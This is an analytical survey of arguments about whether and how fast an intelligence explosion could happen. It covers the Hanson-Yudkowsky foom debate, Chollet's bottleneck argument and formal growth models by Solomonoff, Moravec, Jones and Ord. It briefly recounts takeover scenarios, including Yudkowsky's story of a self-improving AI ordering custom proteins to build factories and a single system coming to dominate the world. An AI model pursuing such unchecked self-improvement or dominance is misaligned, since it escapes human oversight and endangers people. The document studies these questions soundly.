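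William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, asks in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) why AGI would need a perfect model of the brain at all. He argues that a machine could do what a brain does without doing it in the same way. He also objects that Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides, which human drivers don't have. He notes that Landgrebe and Smith say only that complex systems don't meet the conditions for any *known* type of mathematical model. To show that AGI is impossible, they would have to rule out every other type, and they don't.

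The most doubtful premise is that we can build only what we can model. As Chalmers suggests in his reply to Aleksander, machine learning or artificial evolution could produce a system as intelligent as a person even if nobody writes equations that predict how a human brain behaves.

In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Landgrebe and Smith answer two arguments against their view. One, which resembles Chalmers's emulation argument, is that computers can in principle simulate any physical system, including a brain. Its defenders often appeal to universal approximation theorems. Roughly, these show that for any function in a very wide class, some neural network approximates it as closely as we like. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this argument establishes nothing. They are right that it doesn't show AGI to be practically possible, since a theorem that a suitable network exists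 doesn't specify how large the network is or how to train it. But refuting an argument that AGI is possible doesn't prove that it is impossible.

The other argument is that rising benchmark scores show that machines are acquiring general abilities. Landgrebe and Smith reply that recent audits seriously undermine the benchmarks. Flawed tests are a good reason to doubt how much progress machines have made, but they are not evidence of a mathematical barrier.

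People have wrongly concluded that something was impossible because they couldn't conceive how it could work. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that we would never learn what the stars are made of, because he couldn't see how anyone would find out without going there. Within about thirty years, scientists were identifying chemical elements in stars from their light. Nobody can conceive of a working perpetual motion machine either, but physicists have a much better reason to say it is impossible, because it would break the laws of thermodynamics.

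### How far away are the limits?

Some limits do follow from physics. Walsh lists the universe's many fundamental limits among his reasons for doubt, and Yampolskiy had himself described how the speed of light and quantum noise limit computation. Like Chalmers, Yampolskiy replies that these limits may be too far away to prevent an intelligence explosion. He adds that they might move, since physical constants may change over time, but this is speculative and his argument doesn't depend on it.

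Physical limits on computation can be far above the human level. Hutter cites estimates that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 to 10^16 operations per second. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations per second. Nobody knows how to build anything close to Lloyd's computer, and Hutter and Walsh both point out that more operations don't guarantee more intelligence. Still, a limit more than 10^34 times as high as the brain's estimated speed can't be what stops machines just above the human level. The speed of light is also a limit far above human ability. Astronauts in orbit travel about 600 times as fast as the fastest sprinter, and light travels about 39,000 times as fast as the astronauts.

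For particular tasks, the limit can be much closer. In 2007 a team of computer scientists solved checkers by proving that the game ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Existing programs already play perfectly, so a superintelligence couldn't beat them. Scientific research and machine design may have some limits of this kind too, but no theorem establishes where they are. To find out, we would have to look at how much better the best designers are than average ones, and whether further gains in ability still improve their designs.

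## Hanson and Yudkowsky on which abstractions to trust

If theorems can't settle how far or how fast machine intelligence could rise, history might help, but theorists first have to decide which past events resemble an intelligence explosion. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008 on their shared blog, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. "Foom" is slang for a very sudden rise in the abilities of an AI that improves itself.

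### Inside and outside views

Someone planning a new kitchen might allow one week to remove the old one, two for pipes and wiring, and three to fit the new one, for a total of six weeks. That is an inside view, a forecast based on how the thing works. An outside view is a forecast based on what happened in similar cases, which forecasters call the reference class. If the neighbours' last ten kitchens took twelve weeks on average, the outside view is that this one will take about twelve. The outside view is often better, because planners tend to be optimistic and can't allow time for problems they don't foresee.

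The same kitchen belongs to many classes, though. The builder's last ten jobs may have averaged seven weeks, while kitchens in houses of this age may have averaged fifteen. To choose well among these classes, a forecaster has to know something about why kitchens run late.

Yudkowsky accepted the outside view for ordinary projects. He thought we could do better where we understand every part precisely, as with the path of the first moon rocket, by calculating a result nobody had seen before. But neither method would work where the underlying causes have changed. The best we can do then, he thought, is to picture the causes and draw loose conclusions only where the support strongly favors one side. He called this the weak inside view.

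### Hanson's growth eras

Hanson took his reference class from the long history of economic growth. His 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, divides the human past into three eras, each of which eventually settled into a fairly steady growth rate.

| Era | Time needed to double | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | About 250,000 years | – |
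| Farming | About 900 years | About 250-fold |
| Industry | About 15 years | About 60-fold |

Hanson measures the first era by population, which he estimates rose from 10,000 to 4 million in two million years. Each change of era took less time than the old economy had needed to double. He infers that another such change would make growth 60 to 250 times as fast, and that the world economy would then double in a week to a month. His rounded figures imply slower growth, since dividing the current doubling time of fifteen years by 250 gives about three weeks, and dividing it by 60 gives three months.

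The likely date of the next change also depends on which past eras Hanson compares with the industrial era. By his count, the economy doubled nine times in the hunting era and seven times in the farming era. It had doubled ten times in the industrial era by 2008, so by that standard a change was overdue. Using a more speculative comparison with an era before humans, in which brains doubled in size 16 times, he expected the next change by around 2075.

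Hanson thought the most likely cause was machines that could do most human work, probably brain emulations. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, and manufacturers could produce these machines much faster than people can raise and educate children. This wouldn't have to be an intelligence explosion, because the machines could stay at human level.

Hanson had only two fairly well-documented changes to work from. He wrote that it would be foolish either to expect every pattern to continue or to ignore the patterns we see. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series broke, Hanson put the chance at between a quarter and a half.

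### One system or the whole economy?

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and would have an almost unprecedented impact. Their largest disagreement was about whether a single hand-coded AI might go, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Hanson instead forecast that the whole economy would double every month, with no single machine taking over.

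To explain his doubts, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which plans to develop tools that help improve one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He thought the closest real example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 his team showed the public a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Yet the tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools, and by the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding.

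Hanson's explanation was that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Economists who study innovation have applied ideas like this to many cases. Hanson called such ideas abstractions because they keep some features of a thing and ignore the rest. He trusted economists' abstractions about growth because thousands of researchers had tested them over decades, and he complained that Yudkowsky relied on abstractions Yudkowsky had worked out himself.

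Hanson used the example of a hammer to argue that the right abstraction depends on the purpose. To judge whether a hammer is safe to hold up in a lightning storm, we consider its length and whether it conducts electricity, and to judge how hard it is to carry in a tool kit, we consider its volume and mass. Yudkowsky replied that shape matters too. A thin pin ten feet long has little volume but would be a nuisance to pack, and we notice this only by picturing someone trying to pack it. He concluded that we need causal reasoning to choose an abstraction. This seems right, and it applies to Hanson's growth eras, since we have to decide whether the speed of growth is the feature that makes them comparable with AI.

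### A mind that improves its own design

Yudkowsky was astonished that anyone would compare Engelbart's mouse with a self-improving AI. Engelbart's team improved its tools, but its members' brains stayed the same. Yudkowsky thought this held for nearly all human progress. People have invented writing and scientific methods to help them think, but they have not redesigned the brain. An AI that understood its own code could redesign the process that produces its improvements. An AI too weak to do this well would make little progress, but past some threshold he expected its abilities to increase rapidly.

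Yudkowsky used Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, to show how a change in causes can undermine a trend. In 2008 he was happy for people to extend the curve to 2015. But the trend had come from human engineers thinking at human speed. He said he would be "downright indignant" if minds that ran a million times as fast took over the work and progress didn't speed up. He declined to predict how much faster it would be, or whether growth would still be exponential.

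Hanson had tried to test this account in June 2008, months before the main debate. As he understood it, the largest jumps in growth should have come with natural selection and human culture, and the next largest with cells, sex, writing and science. He found little evidence of this. Of five dramatic events in the fossil record, perhaps two matched the second group and none matched the first. The jumps that came with humans, farming and industry seemed similar in size, although the jump with humans should have been much larger. Writing did appear at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote didn't help farmers much.

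Yudkowsky wanted to compare designers, whether natural selection or people, by how much they search and how good their designs are, rather than by growth rates. Hanson's test may therefore not address Yudkowsky's claim. But nobody knows how to measure search or design quality across cells, cats and sciences, so Yudkowsky's account is hard to test.

### The choice of class

The debate supplies several reference classes for advanced AI, and each leads to a different forecast.

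| Class of past cases | What happened | Forecast for advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| New technologies from 1950 to 2003 | World growth stayed fairly steady | Growth hardly changes |
| The rise of farming and of industry | Growth sped up 60- to 250-fold, and many groups shared in it | The whole economy doubles within weeks or months |
| Teams that build tools to build tools, such as Engelbart's | Other people adopted the ideas, and the team took over nothing | No single project dominates |
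| The first molecule that copied itself | All later life descended from it | One system could shape everything that follows |

Yudkowsky used the origin of life to show how large an event could be, without extrapolating from it. He argued that before life began, no trend in the history of stars and planets would have led anyone to expect a squirrel. He admitted that he might not have foreseen one either, even after seeing the first self-replicating molecule. The example shows that someone taking an outside view can miss something enormous, but not that they would have predicted it with a weak inside view.

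In *The Outside View's Domain*, a dialogue that Yudkowsky wrote before the main debate, one character says that comparisons get weaker as the cases become less alike. If we have seen many people sleep, we can be fairly sure the next person will sleep for about eight hours, but we should be less sure about a cat. Another character worries that every software manager will then claim that their project is as different from other projects as a cat is from a human. The first character replies that such managers are fools. That may be true, but the reply gives no way to tell a foolish claim of this kind from a correct one.

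Yudkowsky also objected to Hanson forecasting one-month doublings without knowing what the next big invention would be. If it were a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, he could believe in a doubling time of about seven years, but with a self-improving AI, doublings might take much less than a month. Hanson answered that his estimate covered all the possible inventions together and did not imply that each would have the same effect. This makes the estimate easier to defend but less useful for predicting what a self-improving AI in particular would do.

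### Returns on reinvested thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recast the dispute as a question about returns on investment. An AI could use its intelligence to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, and these would make it more intelligent. He asked whether each round of reinvestment would yield enough to sustain the next. This question is close to Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which Yudkowsky quotes.

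He illustrated the question with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Its behaviour depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If *k* is above 1, the number of neutrons keeps growing. As the team pulled a control rod out of the pile in stages, the neutron count rose each time and then levelled off. Before the last pull, Fermi predicted that the count would keep climbing, although someone judging only by the earlier stages would have expected it to level off again. The count doubled every two minutes until the team stopped the reaction 28 minutes later.

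The value of *k* was only 1.0006, and growth was slow because a few of the neutrons emerged after a delay. Had *k* been 1.0006 without counting those late neutrons, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second, or grown about a thousandfold in one second. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that minds behave like uranium. Fermi could predict the change because he understood neutrons, and Yudkowsky admits that nobody understands thinking nearly as well. He hoped only to find out which of three broad cases we are in:

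- **Fizzle.** Each further gain takes far more effort than the last, and self-improvement dies away. If every doubling in the number of researchers added the same amount to their output, going from one researcher to a million would add that amount only about 20 times.
- **Combustion.** Returns are just high enough to sustain growth. AI gradually speeds up the whole economy, and no single system matters much. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, but noted that Hanson hadn't confirmed it.
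- **Explosion.** An AI gains so much from each round, and can reinvest it so quickly, that it leaves everyone else behind.

Yudkowsky thought that human evolution, Moore's law and the history of chess programs were all relevant to choosing which abstractions to trust. His case for an intelligence explosion relied most on evolution. He argued that gains in intelligence don't seem to have become drastically harder, because going from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus*, an earlier relative, to *Homo erectus*. He also argued that brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection would have kept enlarging them only if extra brain tissue was becoming more and more useful.

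This evidence is relevant, but it concerns survival and reproduction, which may not reward the same abilities as machine design. It also comes from our own lineage, and the observation selection effect that Shulman and Bostrom described makes success there look easier than it may have been. Yudkowsky called his short version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". He wanted each side to state its assumptions about returns formally and say which of them history had already ruled out.

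In Yudkowsky's story of an intelligence explosion, an AI improves itself until it can predict the structure of proteins, and then orders custom proteins from laboratories to build tiny factories. In 2020 AlphaFold, a specialised program that didn't redesign itself, predicted many protein structures about as accurately as laboratory methods. This shows that people can reach one of the story's milestones without an intelligence explosion, though it doesn't refute the story.

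### Chollet on bottlenecks

François Chollet, who created the Keras software library for building neural networks, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Yudkowsky quoted much of it in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he worked.

Chollet held that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture. He asked whether a newborn human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days, and pointed out that a gifted person 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read. He concluded that a better brain alone would achieve little, just as a faster conveyor belt alone does not make a factory produce more.

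Yudkowsky agreed that a mind needs some experience of its surroundings, but replied that it might not need much. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, and within three days it had surpassed everything people had learned about the game. A single system can therefore outdo the accumulated work of many people at one task. But the rules of Go are exact, and the program could play millions of games on a computer. An AI that designs other AIs may have to wait for experiments and new chips.

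Chollet also argued that if intelligence were so powerful, people with very high IQs would have exceptional power over the world, and they don't. Yudkowsky answered that all humans have nearly the same kind of brain. The cleverest chimpanzee can't build a rocket, but we would have been wrong to conclude that no human could walk on the Moon.

The second half of Chollet's case rests on his own reference class, self-improving systems. He wrote that these are everywhere, since money makes more money, empires use their armies to expand, and better robots help build better robots. In the AI Podcast interview *François Chollet*, he says that self-improvement is real but that improving one part of a system turns another part into a bottleneck. His main example is science. He thought physicists made about as much progress between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, even though each discovery helps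 make others.

Yudkowsky replied that the world economy has grown exponentially. That refutes Chollet's claim that no complex real-world system grows this way, but not his claim about science. Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent scientific progress looked linear, but he blamed human bureaucracies and didn't expect a single well-organised AI to have the same trouble. The computer scientist Boaz Barak disagreed in a blog post on the essay. He thought scientific progress had been accelerating, because scientists use their results to build better tools. For example, quantum physics helped engineers build computers, and physicists now use computers for simulations.

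This is hard to settle without an agreed way to count discoveries. Even if progress has been linear, we still need to know how many researchers and how much money it took. Steady output from a growing workforce would suggest that discoveries are getting harder to make, and economists have tried to measure this directly.

The size of the bottleneck matters more than whether there is one. Yudkowsky suggested that if AI researchers thought a thousand times as fast, progress might speed up only fiftyfold. That is roughly the speed-up to expect if researchers now spend 2% of their working time on things that faster thinking couldn't shorten, such as waiting for programs to run. At 20%, the speed-up would be only about fivefold, and at 50%, about twofold.

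### Cegłowski's outside view of the theorists

In a talk, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski applied the outside view to people who believe in superintelligence. He compared them with the many groups that have expected the world to be transformed soon, most of which were wrong and behaved self-destructively. Other warning signs, he said, were that people who take the idea seriously come to believe that vast amounts of value and power are at stake and end up with something like a religion.

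MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* answers eleven objections of this kind and eleven about the technology itself. It notes that many people have wrongly believed they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason would have lost. It also gives the hypothetical example of the crop scientist Norman Borlaug predicting that he would save a billion lives. People could have dismissed him because almost nobody in history could truthfully say that. But the same objection would apply to everyone who made that prediction, so it can't help us identify who was right.

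This is a good reply to someone who stops at the outside view, but Cegłowski's comparison still gives us a reason to start with a low probability. Suppose that only one in a thousand predictions of a transformed world comes true, and that arguments of a certain quality are a hundred times as common among the true predictions as among the false ones. A prediction backed by such an argument would still have only about a 9% chance of being true. These figures are invented, but the hundredfold ratio matters as much as the one-in-a-thousand rate, and we have to examine the arguments themselves to estimate it.

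Some of Cegłowski's objections to the technology also rely on a choice of comparison. In the 1930s, Australian soldiers tried to wipe out large numbers of emus and the birds outmanoeuvred them, which suggests that the more intelligent side doesn't always win. MIRI's respondent pointed instead to mosquitoes, which people could now attack by releasing males with a gene that makes them father only sons. He argued that the side that learns faster gains the advantage over repeated conflicts. The mosquitoes are the closer comparison for a contest that lasts long enough for one side to invent new methods, though the emus are a useful warning about a single encounter.

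### What each side would have to show

To support his abstraction, Hanson would have to show that the earlier jumps in growth had a common cause that would still operate once machines did most of the research. With only two well-measured jumps, their similar size could be a coincidence. He would also need evidence that knowledge about AI leaks easily between competitors. He thinks such leaks are the main reason that farming and industry, unlike the first form of life, did not end with one winner.

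Yudkowsky would need a measure of design ability that others could apply, and evidence that after a system improves its own design, it finds further improvements fast enough to keep going. He would also need to show that most of the gains come from the system itself and not from chips, data and ideas that the rest of the world supplies.

If AI systems did more and more AI research while rivals kept catching up with the leading project, that would favour Hanson's view. If the leader instead pulled steadily further ahead, that would favour Yudkowsky's, unless the leader simply had more money or chips.

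Hanson also thought brain emulation was more likely to produce human-level AI first, while Yudkowsky thought direct programming was. Engineers have since made the most progress by training neural networks on huge amounts of data, which involves neither copying a brain nor writing the program's abilities by hand.

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in person in 2011, and in 2013 Yudkowsky was still defending a sudden takeoff and attributing the rival view to Hanson. By 2017 he held the same position but framed the question differently. In MIRI's reply to Chollet, he wrote that he would now talk about "capability gain", meaning how a system's power grows with more resources and better design, and that recursive self-improvement was only one part of this. Go programs, for example, had recently improved very fast without redesigning themselves. The new framing makes his position easier to test,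 because researchers can study how AI systems gain ability without waiting for one that rewrites its own code. It also weakens his earlier reason for setting past cases aside, which was that none of them involved a mind improving its own design.

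## Growth equations for an intelligence explosion

Yudkowsky wanted people who disagree about an intelligence explosion to state their assumptions about returns formally. One way to do this is with a growth equation, which specifies how fast a quantity rises at each level, so we can calculate whether growth levels off, continues steadily or keeps accelerating. Mathematicians say that a quantity in such an equation diverges when it has a finite-time singularity.

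### Solomonoff and Moravec

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the speed explosion, with its endless doublings of computing speed in four years, to explain a model by Ray Solomonoff. The version that Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, published also takes account of money. He asked what would happen once machines could do the work of computer scientists, and used three quantities:

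- c is the size of the community of computer scientists, counting people and machines together. The people alone count as 1.
- x is the computing power that a dollar buys, which starts at 1.
- R is the rate of spending on machines. If R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much capacity as the whole human community has.

His first equation is dc/dt = Rx, where dc/dt is the rate at which c rises. The community grows faster when people spend more or when each dollar buys more. His second equation, d(ln x)/dt = ac, makes the percentage growth of x proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff set a at 0.173, so a community of size 1 doubles x every four years and a community of size 2 doubles it every two years.

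Together the equations give dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R. Because the rate rises with the square of c, the community becomes infinite in a finite time for any positive R. Solomonoff calculated that this takes about 4.6 years if R is 1, 11 years if R is 0.1, and 21.5 years if R is 0.01. Cutting spending to a hundredth therefore makes the wait less than five times as long.

Solomonoff wrote that infinities in science usually indicate that the equations have stopped being valid, so he did not expect an infinite number of computer scientists. He thought the critical assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper at an exponential rate. But he found it very likely that the community could grow at least a hundredfold in the eleven years of his middle case. He suggested that a community of that size might produce the last century's inventions in a single year.

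The roboticist Hans Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, asked how strong the feedback must be to produce a singularity. He first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed. Speed then grows exponentially if people add knowledge at a steady pace, but becomes infinite in a finite time if computers add it at a rate proportional to their speed. Moravec thought the multiplying assumption too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, so he tried weaker ones. Growth is exponential if computing power is only proportional to knowledge, but power still becomes infinite in a finite time if it is proportional to the square of knowledge. The square might arise because both the power of each computer and the number of computers rise with knowledge.

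Four years later, Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, looked for the exact boundary. If x starts at 1 and grows at the rate x^(1 + 1/n), it diverges at time n. With an exponent of 2, it diverges at time 1; with 1.1, at time 10; and with 1.01, at time 100. As the exponent approaches 1, this time grows without limit, but x stops diverging in finite time only when the exponent reaches 1.

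In a 1999 mailing-list thread, *Re: Hans Moravec*, Hal Finney doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to computing power. He expected diminishing returns, and losses from coordinating ever more computers and people. Another participant complained that exercises like Moravec's were attempts to reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth.

### Sandberg's survey

Economists have growth equations that diverge, such as Michael Kremer's model, which Sandberg (2009) describes in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. In this model, larger populations have more ideas, and better technology feeds more people. The growth rate of technology is proportional to population, and population rises until people have only enough to live on. Population then grows at a percentage rate proportional to its own size, so each doubling takes half as long as the last.

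Sandberg's main finding is that even slightly increasing returns tend to produce radical growth in a model. Explosive equations are therefore easy to write, and we learn little from another one. It is harder to show that the quantities in the equation correspond to something real. He warns that people who already believe in a singularity are more likely to try fitting explosive curves to data. He also criticises the opposite bias in some economists, who reject any equation in which knowledge becomes infinite in finite time, even though an equation can describe a few decades well without holding forever.

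Machines could also overtake people suddenly without any acceleration, so a sudden arrival would not show that they were speeding up their own improvement. Sandberg formalises a sketch by Yudkowsky in which machine intelligence rises at a constant rate and human intelligence stays the same. Suppose machines start at zero on some scale and gain one point a year, while all people score between 50 and 52. The machines would seem stupid for 50 years, then become cleverer than everyone in the next two.

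In 2009 Sandberg noted a lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur. The models he surveyed concerned populations, computers and economic output. Ord makes a similar point about recent work, which usually models the efficiency of AI systems rather than their intelligence.

### The power-law equation

Most recent models come down to a single equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is the capability of AI systems, measured on a scale the modeller chooses, and dA/dt is the rate at which it rises. The constant k sets the overall pace. The returns parameter r determines how strongly present capability speeds further gains. If r is 0, A rises by the same amount each year. If r is 1, it rises by the same percentage each year, which is exponential growth. If r is above 1, the percentage keeps rising.

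In this worked example, A starts at 1 and k is 0.5 a year. A initially grows at a rate of 50% a year in all three columns.

| Year | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.61 | 1.65 | 1.69 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 12 | 32 |
| 8 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 9 | 25 | 90 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 32 | 148 | Diverges |

The figures come from solving the equation, which gives A = (1 + (1 − r)kt)^(1/(1 − r)) for any r other than 1. With r = 1.2 and k = 0.5, this becomes A = (1 − 0.1t)^(−5). In year nine, the term in brackets falls to 0.1, so A is 100,000. In year ten, the term reaches zero and A has no finite value.

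With r = 1, every doubling takes about 1.39 years. With r = 0.8, the first doubling takes 1.49 years and each later one takes 15% longer than the one before. With r = 1.2, the first takes 1.29 years and each later one takes 13% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. The four-year speed explosion has r = 2, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

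After one year the largest and smallest figures in the table differ by only 5%, so it would be hard to tell the three apart from a rough measurement of A. An r barely above 1 is even harder to detect. With r = 1.01, A is about 100 in year nine, compared with 90 for r = 1, and it doesn't diverge until year 200.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains a less mathematical version of the same idea, in which intelligence rises at a rate equal to optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort put into improving a system. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, which is high when a lot of effort produces a small gain.

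Suppose a system does all its own design work, so that optimisation power is proportional to A. If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to A, the two cancel out and A rises by the same amount each year. To get r = 1.2, recalcitrance has to fall by about 37% each time A increases tenfold, and to get r = 0.8 it has to rise by about 58%. The ratio is close to a definition of recalcitrance, because we can measure recalcitrance only by seeing how much a given effort achieves. It is useful mainly because it separates how much effort is going in from how hard the next improvement is, which are easy to confuse.

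### Deriving r from Jones's model

The economist Charles Jones proposed a model in 1995 that suggests where r might come from. Ord writes its central equation as:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity. The other two symbols represent reasons research slows down.

- λ (lambda) measures how much researchers get in one another's way, which economists call stepping on toes. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2^λ. If λ is 1 they don't interfere at all, and if λ is 0.7 twice as many researchers make only 1.62 times as much progress.
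- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, which economists call fishing out. Each time technology doubles, the percentage growth that the same researchers can achieve falls by a factor of 2^β. If β is 1 it halves, and if β is 0.5 it falls by 29%.

If the number of researchers is fixed and β is positive, technology can't even sustain exponential growth. In Jones's account, exponential growth has lasted because the population has kept rising. For example, if the number of researchers grows by 2% a year, with λ = 0.5 and β = 1, technology eventually grows by 1% a year.

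AI changes this if software can do the research. Tom Davidson and other economic modellers let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research a given amount of computing can do. The workforce is then L = CA, where C is the amount of computing devoted to the work. Putting CA in place of L gives:

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1 − β) = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

If C stays fixed, this is the power-law equation with k = δC^λ and r = 1 + λ − β, so r is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. Doubling efficiency doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also makes new ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2 and efficiency diverges. If we swap the two values, r is 0.8 and efficiency grows more slowly than an exponential. More computing doesn't change r, but it makes the divergence happen sooner. With λ = 0.7,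 doubling C would move the divergence in the table from year ten to about year six.

Some authors define r differently. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses r for the ratio λ/β. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, Ord's r is 1.2 and theirs is 1.4. Both definitions put the threshold for divergence at 1, but other values of r aren't interchangeable.

Jones assumed that λ is at most 1, but Solomonoff had a reason to doubt this for machines. He offered no measurements, but suggested in an afterthought to his paper that human scientists work together inefficiently because they communicate mostly through speech, while the parts of one large machine could share everything they know in detail. Multiplying the machine's capacity by n might then raise its scientific output much more than n times, which would mean a λ above 1.

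An explosion in this model, which Ord calls a labour explosion, increases the amount of research labour without necessarily making any researcher cleverer. He treats it as something like a lower bound on what could happen, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent whenever that was the better use of their time. This seems reasonable if such work is possible, but we can't tell from the equation whether it is.

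### Growth that is faster than exponential but never diverges

In the power-law equation, all growth faster than exponential diverges. Ord shows that this is a result of the form of the equation and not a general fact about feedback. He replaces kA^r with any function f(A), so that dA/dt = f(A), and asks how long A takes to become infinite. The time needed for each small gain is the size of the gain divided by the speed at that level, so the total is:

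t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from the starting level to infinity

A diverges if this total is finite and f(A) stays positive as A grows. Ord calls the first requirement the blow-up condition.

His main example is f(A) = A log A. At this speed A rises faster than any exponential, because its percentage growth rate is log A, which increases without limit. Yet A never reaches infinity in a finite time. If t is in years and the logarithm is natural, A takes about 0.69 years to go from 10 to 100, the same time to go from 100 to 10,000, and the same again to reach 100 million. Each of these steps squares A, and it would take infinitely many of them to reach infinity. Moravec had found nearly the same case in 2003, and had shown that squaring the logarithmic factor makes A reach infinity in a finite time.

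*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists many such functions, including these:

| Speed f(A) | How A grows | Does it diverge? |
|---|---|---|
| √A | With the square of time | No |
| A | Exponentially | No |
| A log A | As an exponential of an exponential | No |
| A (log A)² | Faster than any hyperbola | Yes |
| A² | As a hyperbola, 1/(t* − t) | Yes |
| e^A | As −log(t* − t), very slowly until the end | Yes |

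As the last row shows, A can be small shortly before it diverges. If A starts at 0 with f(A) = e^A, and time is in years, A diverges after exactly one year. Half a minute before then, A is still only about 14.

Ord suggests one way an equation like A log A could arise, although it might seem too special to matter. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to log A because researchers learn a little from one another. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had used similar reasoning to argue for this form, partly because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord admits that the range of such functions is narrow, and that fishing out or stepping on toes could easily take growth outside it. He would regard this case as a footnote, except that the equations so far ignore the time each round of improvement takes.

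### Generation time and Ord's theorem

In the equations above, every tiny gain in capability immediately speeds up the next one. In practice, AI systems have to design a successor, train it and put it to work before a gain can speed up the next. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

Suppose the generation time is one year and each generation adds A² to A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 after five years. The solution to the corresponding equation, dA/dt = A², diverges after one year. The stepwise version never diverges, because only finitely many generations fit into any period and each adds a finite amount. This is true however large the finite gains are, as long as the generation time stays above some positive minimum.

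Growth in steps can diverge only if the steps keep getting shorter. Ord states the exact requirement as a theorem. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the generation times of successive rounds. Then A diverges if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The sum of all the generation times is finite. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, because infinitely many steps then fit into a finite time.
2. The sum of all the gains is infinite, so A would pass every level if the rounds went on forever. Ord calls this the boundlessness condition.

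The proof is short. If the first condition fails, only finitely many rounds happen before any given date, so A is still finite then. If the second fails, A never passes some fixed level, however many rounds happen. If both hold, infinitely many rounds finish by a certain date, so A passes every level before that date.

Success on one condition can't make up for failure on the other. One of Ord's example loops has a generation time of 1/n for the nth round and multiplies A by 2^A each time. Its generation times, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, add up without limit, so A never diverges. Another loop has a slightly shorter generation time of 1/n^1.01 and adds only 1/n to A each time. Its generation times add up to about 100.6, while its total gains grow without limit, so A diverges.

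The example also shows that divergence and speed are different things. If time is in years and A starts at 1, the loop that never diverges reaches a 620-digit number in just over two years. In the same time, the loop that does diverge adds about 2 to A. It has added about 69 after fifty years and about 516 after a hundred, and nearly all of its infinite rise comes in the last seven months before it diverges.

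Doubling time doesn't show the difference, because it depends on both how long a round takes and how much it achieves. If every round takes a year but the gains keep increasing, the doubling time can shrink towards zero even though A never diverges.

### Delays and the replies to Ord

Li and colleagues, whose paper cites Ord's, prove a similar result for a continuous model. They start from the equation derived from Jones's model, but assume that an improvement adds to the research workforce only after a fixed delay. Any delay greater than zero prevents divergence, but growth can still be very fast. With a delay of three months and the values of λ and β that they use for illustration, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that pace, a system that has improved a thousandfold would have improved a millionfold about six months later, and a trillionfold about six months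 after that.

Their proof depends on where the delay occurs, and they note that it doesn't cover a system with an extra feedback channel that works instantly. Someone could use this exception to challenge Ord's conclusion, because some improvements take effect almost at once. For example, an AI system can rewrite its surrounding software in seconds. Ord replies that such quick loops make up only a small part of AI research and would soon run out of improvements if nothing else changed. According to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, software has the shortest delays, which come from training new models, and chip production has the longest, which come from building new factories.

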